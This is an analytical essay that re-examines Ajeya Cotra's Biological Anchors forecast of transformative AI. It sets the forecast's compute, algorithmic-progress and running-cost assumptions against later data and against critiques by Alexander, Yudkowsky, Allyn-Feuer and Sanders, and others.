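For 2020 to 2025, neither number is right. Cotra projected that spending would quadruple every year, which makes the product about 7.5. The observed rate depends on whose compute figure one uses. Alexander's 3.6-fold gives 10.7, Crox's fourfold gives 12, and Epoch AI's latest fivefold gives 15. Over five years, the difference between 7.5-fold and 15-fold annual growth is 1.5 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it from algorithms. That is a real error but not a huge one for a forecast that had to cover about 11 orders of magnitude.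 The difference is much bigger after 2025, when Cotra expected growth to drop to 2.5-fold. Most forecasters now expect it to stay several times faster than that for at least a few years.

### The crossing with observed rates

With Cotra's inputs, the medium-horizon requirement was 7.1 OOM above available compute in 2025. Growth of 10.7-fold a year is 1.03 OOM a year, which closes that gap in 6.9 years, around 2032. To see which correction does the work, one can change the rates separately, with and without the limits she put on algorithms (3 OOM in total) and on spending (1% of GDP):

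| Growth from 2025 | Her limits kept | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2045 | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2045 | 2035 |
| Compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 2039 | 2035 |
| Both | 2038 | 2032 |

(The middle column assumes that 1.49 of the 3.6 comes from better chips and the rest from spending.)

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. For this anchor, that is true only if the forecaster also drops Cotra's 3 OOM limit on algorithmic progress. At her slow rate, algorithms reach that limit in 2040, before the crossing, so reaching it sooner leaves the date at 2045. Without the limits, correcting compute growth helps exactly as much as correcting algorithms. Her assumption that spending growth would slow after 2025 therefore contributed about as much to the error as her halving times, although it has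 attracted far less criticism.

Holding the gap at 7.1 OOM is also slightly inconsistent, because it applies the faster algorithmic progress only from 2025. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the requirement had fallen to 1.2 × 10³² FLOP by 2025. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap in 2025 would have been 5.4 OOM, and it would close around 2030.

All of these dates depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. With the gap set back to 7.1 orders of magnitude and compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the two ends of Ho's interval for that rate give 2028 and 2035. Compute growth is uncertain too, since by September 2026 no known training run had used more compute than Grok 4's.

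Other critics had noticed weak points before the data came in. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, with guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although Hobbhahn had two more years of data. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander never quite understood this objection. It seems right about the late part of her distribution, where spending and algorithms have reached their limits and nearly all further growth in compute comes from cheaper chips, but wrong about the early part.

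### Crox's two corrections

Crox's update tests the same question in a model that includes AI's help with research. He changed the growth rates and the training requirement, first separately and then together:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year at first | Late 2034 |
| New requirement, based on what AI can already automate | 2032 |
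| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change lowered the training requirement for full automation by almost 4 OOM, from the original setting of 10³⁶ FLOP in Davidson's model to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. He estimated that training them had taken up to 10²⁷ effective FLOP, counted with the algorithms of 2022. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about 6 OOM more compute than automating 1% of them. Crox calculated the new requirement by starting from 2.5% instead of 1%.

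Alexander says the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers alone give late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from the lower compute requirement. Crox attributes about half of the change to faster growth. The test doesn't separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, because he raised both rates at once.

Crox considers the growth rates uncontroversial and the new requirement debatable, and he concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. He supports it with METR's tests, in which the AI systems of 2024 matched skilled people working for between half an hour and four hours, depending on the test. In his conservative scenario, systems could automate only 1%, the gap was 8 OOM and progress slowed sharply, which put full automation in 2036. In his aggressive scenario, they could automate 10%, the gap was 4.5 OOM and growth didn't slow at all, which put full automation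 by the end of 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, the aggressive scenario is very unlikely to come true. In the central scenario, AI companies would have automated at least 20% of AI research tasks by now and would automate half by the end of 2027. That is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to count tasks.

Another reason for Cotra's late date, according to a commenter who defends her method under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, is that she left out the speed-up from AI itself before transformative AI arrives. Alexander replies, in effect, that this speed-up had barely begun, which seems right for the years to 2025. Crox's results also suggest that leaving it out isn't the main explanation, because Davidson's model already included the speed-up and still gave 2040 until Crox changed the other inputs. The speed-up may matter more over the next few years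 if METR's recent estimate for Anthropic holds up.

### Anchors that training runs have already passed

The anchors can also be tested, though only weakly. If a training run uses more compute than an anchor requires and the result isn't transformative, the anchor was probably too low. The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has to be converted to the amount those algorithms would have needed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, that amount is 243 times larger, or about 10²⁹ FLOP.

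This is more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹. The result changes with the rate:

| Algorithmic gain a year, 2020–2025 | Grok 4's run with 2020 algorithms | Above the lifetime median? | Above the short-horizon median? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22-fold (Cotra, lifetime anchor) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No | No |
| 1.57-fold (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No | No |
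| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Yes | No |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Yes | No |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's guess) | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The run exceeds the lifetime median if algorithms improved more than 1.8-fold a year, and exceeds the short-horizon median if they improved more than 7.2-fold a year. Both rates are well within the disputed range.

At the threefold rate, passing the lifetime anchor's median weakens the forecast very little, because that anchor has only 5% of the weight and passing the median rules out about half of that. The short-horizon anchor, which has 20%, will be tested soon. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest run will reach 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms around 2027, nine years earlier than with Cotra's inputs. If a run of that size produced nothing transformative, that would be the first serious evidence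 against one of her main anchors.

A forecaster who uses the tenfold rate of algorithmic progress gets a medium-horizon crossing around 2027, but must also accept that developers passed the short-horizon median in 2025 without producing transformative AI. That shifts the remaining probability towards the higher anchors.

### Cotra's own revisions

In August 2022, before the data came in, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had been imagining a model that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research, because the resulting AI systems could soon automate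 the rest. Faster measured progress in algorithms was not among her main reasons.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Her main argument for long horizons had been that the model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, but a model that speeds up AI research by writing code might not need that ability. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. So part of the ten-year shift comes from the change of target and isn't evidence that AI was progressing faster than she had forecast.

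One piece of evidence instead pointed to a later date. Her formula implied about two data points per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model of the same size needs about ten times as much training compute. Some readers found the later date absurd, because Hoffmann's team had discovered how to train models with less compute. Both views are reasonable, because the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Needing more data raises the compute requirement if the forecaster sets the model's size by comparing it with a brain, but a more efficient training method lowers the requirement if the forecaster fixes performance. The odd result comes from using the brain to set the number of parameters, which is a good reason to prefer requirements based on measured performance.

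Cotra also named her biases. She had a motive to revise her dates too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She couldn't tell what the net effect of these pressures was. Her surprise in 2022 at how little companies were doing with language models was soon outdated, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

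Her expectations had moved again by October 2025, when she told 80,000 Hours that AI would "probably" beat the best human experts at every task done remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. She expected such systems to direct human workers in building robots, and thought that within perhaps a year or two the robots could run the factories that make the AI's own chips. This milestone differs from the one in her 2020 report, but together her expectations imply a transformed economy roughly fifteen years before her original median. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year's progress in software engineering, and by February she thought they were much too conservative.

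### The older dates, and a critic's

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the record of brain-based forecasting surprisingly good. It says Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said, though that comparison is a guess. I. J. Good's forecast of 1993 and Moravec's of 2010 were wrong. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, Legg's of the late 2020s and Moravec's later one of 2040 could still prove right and are now among mainstream forecasts.

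Moravec's hardware forecast has done better than his first date for AI, since a single H100 already matches Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing power. If Kurzweil turns out to be right, part of the reason will be that companies have bought hundreds of thousands of such chips to train their models, an expense his forecast left out.

Yudkowsky considers Cotra's 2050 forecast a plain failure. One commenter doubts that Yudkowsky's own predictions will look better, pointing out that in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky answers that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he gave a direction only because people insisted. He was right about the direction, since he told Cotra her timelines were too long, but it isn't yet clear that anybody's date was right.

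### Whether forecasters tune the inputs to the answer

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet years earlier, changing each input to what he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky made a more general criticism, asking why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs they like.

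Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think it had happened in that order. As he remembered it, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he said it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this. He sees a model as a tool for stating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions.

The method gives different dates for different inputs, as any useful formula would, so this alone doesn't prove that the inputs were tuned to produce a particular date. Inputs need support apart from the date they produce, and most of Cotra's had it. Alexander considered whether social pressure had shaped her answer, and became less inclined to believe it after looking into the details. Only one directly relevant study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little room to choose the rate of progress, and he thinks her date would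 still have been far too late if she had rounded that study's rate up instead of down. One of his readers objected that her 2022 revision changed several other assumptions and moved the date by ten years, so she must have had more freedom than that. The reader is right, because the length of the horizon, the weights on the anchors and the two limits were all matters of judgement, and they affect the date at least as much as the halving time does.

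There is some evidence that forecasters will accept a model's result over their own intuition. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model gave dates for full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled automated research. Kokotajlo felt strongly that the milestone was less than five years away, but decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later. He probably would not have done that if he had only wanted support for his existing view. Over the following year, though, the group's dates moved back towards his intuition, so this case is better evidence of his honesty than of the model's accuracy.

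The group's summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is more ambiguous. The forecasters improved their model and added evidence, and they felt somewhat more confident because their dates became only slightly earlier. Agreement between an old method and a new one is reassuring if the new one could easily have given a different result, but much less so if the same people chose the inputs to both and already knew the first result when they chose the second set. An outsider can't tell from the final date which of these happened, but can check the inputs one by one as data arrive if the forecaster published them in advance. Cotra published hers, so her critics can identify precisely where she went wrong.

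## What the crossing year does and does not imply

A crossing in 2032 means that one project could afford the training run in that year. It doesn't mean that anyone will have trained the model by then, or that the model will have transformed the economy. Predicting when those things will happen requires assumptions about research, business and politics that the crossing formula doesn't include.

Cotra distinguished the probability that enough compute will be affordable by a given year from the probability that TAI will arrive by then. The first assumes that spending, prices and algorithms follow their usual trends. In passages that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she wrote that it would overstate the chance of TAI in the very near term, such as by 2025, because developers would have little time to assemble data, test their systems and satisfy regulators. She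 expected it to understate the chance for a date like 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

### From affordable compute to a trained model

Let A be the chance that the compute is affordable by a given year. A forecaster who wants the chance that a transformative model exists has to add *s*, the chance that somebody has made the training work if the compute is affordable, and *o*, the chance that somebody has found a cheaper route if it isn't:

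**P(model exists) = A × s + (1 − A) × o**

In the next table, A comes from Cotra's model, and the values of *s* and *o* are invented for illustration.

| Year | A | *s* | *o* | Chance that the model exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 2050 | 46% | 80% | 15% | 45% |
| 2100 | 78% | 95% | 50% | 85% |

With these values, the correction lowers the early probability, raises the late one and barely changes the middle one. Cotra weighed the same considerations informally and treated her output as a rough central estimate of when TAI would arrive. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that this estimate was too low.

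The cheaper route might be a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, that lets a system learn without huge amounts of trial and error. Or it might not involve a giant training run. Karnofsky expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and take on broader tasks, until some combination of them automated enough research to be transformative. The crossing formula compares the requirement with a single run, so it would not account for this route.

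Transformative AI could also arrive well after the crossing, because some skills may be hard to teach however much compute a project has. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that people learn most valuable work by doing it, one attempt after another, and that faster chips don't shorten the wait for each result. For example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human chef. An AI that needed a human-style education would take 20 to 30 years to train, even with the right hardware and algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give developers a 40% chance of finding a quicker way in time for 2043.

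Developers can avoid some of the wait by having many copies practise in parallel and pool what they learn, or by using simulations. Programming suits both methods because a computer can check many attempts within minutes. METR's time horizon for software, which measures the tasks models can complete by how long they take people, had grown from seconds to hours by 2025 without any model needing decades of training. The objection seems much stronger for laboratory work, management and robotics, where attempts are slow and simulations are often poor.

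### The crossing as a bound

Karnofsky uses Cotra's model to judge which probabilities are reasonable, not to name a most likely year, because it omits factors that are almost certain to matter. He contrasts it with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra projects that by 2060 a project could afford about the largest training run anyone could imagine needing. Researchers would also have had forty years to remove the other obstacles, so Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI hadn't arrived by then.

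| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

He would normally take mild surprise to mean a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

The bound could fail if the compute-heavy route doesn't work. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* raises this problem for the evolution anchor, because nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, a project could have all the compute that evolution used and still not know how to find a general intelligence with it. This mostly affects the probabilities for late in the century.

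Even a sound bound shows only that TAI needn't arrive later than the date when somebody can afford an expensive method that works. A cheaper method might make it possible earlier. Karnofsky therefore needed other grounds for putting the probability of TAI by 2036 at no more than 50%, mainly that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. He accepts in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that somebody who expects TAI soon for unrelated reasons needn't change their mind because of the model.

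That upper limit now looks too low. The most recent forecasts from Cotra and the AI Futures Project both give dates well before 2036. Neither forecast is for quite the same milestone as TAI, but a probability above 50% for TAI by 2036 is no longer hard to sympathise with.

### New paradigms

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the calculation would become irrelevant long before 2050. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters have a good graph only for the available compute. He compares this to knowing only a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing today's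 minimum.

Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky checked this rate against the past. It implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone using 2006 techniques and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any 2021 system. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and larger networks hardly helped. The 2007 winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody had a standard way to get better results from much more compute.

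He adds that developers look for the cheapest and quickest route. If the crossing is thirty years away, they have that long to find a better method than the one the calculation assumes. The distant date would be wrong anyway if AGI arrived much sooner by a method they already know.

Karnofsky answers that Cotra allowed for other routes, and that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had already led the field for nearly a decade. Methods may have changed faster before 2012 only because none worked very well. He therefore sees no grounds for confidence that something else will dominate by 2040. Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent argue that a paradigm that needs less compute would bring the date forward, which is compatible with the calculated date being an upper bound. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, but separates two opinions. He thinks the biological estimate is very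 weak evidence about the date, and he has other reasons for thinking the calculated date is too late.

So far the new paradigm has not appeared. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds only one relevant break since 2020. Around 2024, developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he doesn't consider this change big enough to count. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, counts it as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations needed.

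The crossing formula can account for a new method, whether or not it counts as a new paradigm, if more compute would let the old method match it. Anson Ho estimates that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about one order of magnitude of compute on some tests, which the formula can count as a year or so of progress. The formula fails when no amount of compute would be enough, as with the techniques of 2006.

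The risk of such a change grows with the length of the forecast. With an illustrative 3% chance each year, the total is 60% over thirty years and 17% over six. Yudkowsky's objection was therefore strong in 2020 against a date of 2050, but is weaker against a crossing around 2032. Alexander also credits him with getting the direction right. Yudkowsky expected TAI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because something would replace it, and Alexander thinks the evidence now favours quick success.

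### Moore's law

Nostalgebraist objects that the forecast restates an assumption about hardware. Once spending and algorithms reach Cotra's limits, cheaper chips are almost the only thing that can raise available compute towards the higher anchors. If computing gets millions of times cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford even an absurdly large requirement, so the elaborate biological estimates have little effect on the forecast.

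The medium-horizon anchor shows how much the crossing year depends on growth in FLOP per dollar. If that growth had stopped in 2025 and Cotra's other inputs were unchanged, available compute would still be 2.2 OOM short when spending reached its ceiling around 2047. Closing the gap through economic growth of 3% a year would take another 170 years. There were also reasons to doubt that chips would keep getting cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that Nvidia's H100 systems cost slightly more per transistor than the A100 systems before them, and noted that TSMC, the leading chipmaker, expected much smaller density gains from its next two generations.

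Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and can still be useful. That is fair, but a slowdown in chip progress, unlike a meteor, was a serious possibility. A better defence is the result Nostalgebraist got by removing all hardware progress from the model. The chance of TAI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. The change removed about 7 OOM of compute, so each OOM lost lowered the chance by roughly six percentage points. This is about what one would expect when the compute requirement is spread over some 20 OOM, and it doesn't suggest that hardware matters more than an equal change in anything else.

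Since then, hardware has improved faster than the sceptics expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured growth of about 27% a year in performance per dollar and expected it to slow, but Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 is 49%. Hardware also matters less for an early crossing. With the observed growth rates and no limits, the medium-horizon crossing comes around 2032, and it would come around 2033 if chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2025.

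### From a trained model to a changed world

A finished model can take years to affect the economy. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms and radiologists used such tools regularly, but hospitals were still short of radiologists. One problem was that the software did less than its test scores suggested. Radiologists also spend much of their time talking to other doctors, and each hospital restricts access to its own data. A more capable model would overcome some of these obstacles faster than others.

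Governments may also step in. One argument in the discussion of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* is that AI could spread with few restrictions, as cars and computers did, or be restricted like nuclear power, human cloning and genetic engineering. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect pressure to regulate to rise sharply once people can see AGI coming. They give a 70% chance that regulation doesn't prevent transformative AGI by 2043, and the same chance that war doesn't. After smaller allowances for pandemics, depressions and delays that AI itself causes or recommends, they put the chance of avoiding all these derailments at 38%. These events could interrupt training as well as deployment, so a forecaster who includes them should count them only once.

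### What a copy costs to run

Even a very capable model won't transform much if it costs far more per hour than the people it would replace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They give the lowest probability, 16%, to the step where an AI as capable as a person can be run for less than $25 an hour.

They estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. About three of the extra orders of magnitude come from a study in which researchers needed roughly 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of one real neuron. The other two come from counting how often a neuron could fire, up to 100 times a second, instead of how often it does, about once a second. If an H100 delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour, that much compute costs between $250,000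 and $2.5 million an hour. They expect better chips to close only one or two orders of magnitude of the gap. At the top of their range, 100 million such AIs would use roughly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A common calculation gives a very different picture. Suppose a project can perform 10³⁰ FLOP in 100 days. Its chips then deliver

10³⁰ / (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP/s

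Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run at human speed. After training, the project could use the same chips to run about 12 million copies. The copies could run day and night, so their total hours would match those of 50 million people working 40-hour weeks.

| Compute for one copy | Copies on the same chips | Cost per hour at 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (Cotra) | 12 million | $25 |
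| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | 1,200 | $250,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | 120 | $2.5 million |

The disagreement is entirely about how much compute it takes to do one person's work. If Cotra's figure is right, the cost of that compute at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own prices would already meet their target of $25 an hour, even with no improvement in chips since 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also accept that an AI may not have to match the brain's computation. They point out that an AI in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell, and they are almost certain that if AGI at human cost exists by 2043, it will be because it needs far less compute than a brain.

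Evidence from existing systems favours a low estimate of the computing power needed for work they can already do. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, which perform about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. If an AI needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s to do a person's work, all of these chips together could have run only five copies. Yet they served the company's customers and supported its research, with models that could complete software tasks that take people hours.

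The size of the networks supports the same conclusion. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model that used a trillion parameters for each token and produced 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fifty copies of this model could run on the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that Cotra allowed for one copy.

This doesn't settle how much it would cost to provide the abilities that AI still lacks. Some of them may require longer computation, and a commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people. If the trillion-parameter model had to pursue 500 lines of reasoning at once, it would use 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost $250 an hour. That is too much for most jobs, though still a thousand times cheaper than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' low estimate. The price of a given level of performance has also been falling several-fold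 a year.

The figure of 12 million copies may also be too high, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train. A drop from 40% to 10% would leave 3 million copies. A smaller training run would also mean fewer copies. A project that trained a transformative model of the same size with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days, could run only 58,000 copies afterwards. If TAI takes unexpectedly little compute to train, it might therefore arrive early but take longer to change the world, unless the model also takes little compute to run.

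Dropping the running-cost step raises Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate from 0.4% to 2.5%. Cheap copies would also need fewer chips, so it makes sense to drop their 46% chance of building enough chips and power plants as well, which gives about 5%. Their milestone also includes capable robots, and removing that requirement raises the estimate to 9%. The remaining doubts are about algorithms, fast learning and derailments.

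### How to state the result

People can draw very different personal forecasts from the same model. Cotra's model gave a median of about 2050. She writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that this was close to her overall view at the time, because other ways of thinking about the question didn't move her far from it. Karnofsky treated the model as his most important input and arrived at about 2060. He also knew several people who arrived at medians of fifteen years or less from their own reading of the report.

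A forecaster should therefore publish the model's output and the overall view separately, and explain the difference. This also helps answer a suspicion Yudkowsky raised about Cotra's median, which was exactly thirty years from 2020. He cited the writer Charles Platt's old observation that predictions of strong AI always put it thirty years away. Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts follow this rule closely, and prominent forecasts have since moved far below thirty years. But if the output and the overall view appear as one number, readers can't tell how much of it came from the calculation.

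The statement also needs a milestone, a base year for the algorithms and the conditions under which the date holds. "AGI in 2032" has none of them. For the crossing around 2032, a usable version would be:

Training a model that could transform the economy would take 5 × 10³³ FLOP with the algorithms of 2025. If the largest possible training run grows 3.6-fold a year from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and algorithms improve threefold a year, one project could obtain the compute it needs in about 2032. This assumes that neither trend reaches a limit first and that no government or company deliberately slows down.

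A forecaster who expects the model to exist in 2035 would add that date in a separate sentence and give the reason for the extra three years, such as time to build training environments. A date for the transformed economy would also need its own sentence, with the assumed cost of running a copy of the model.
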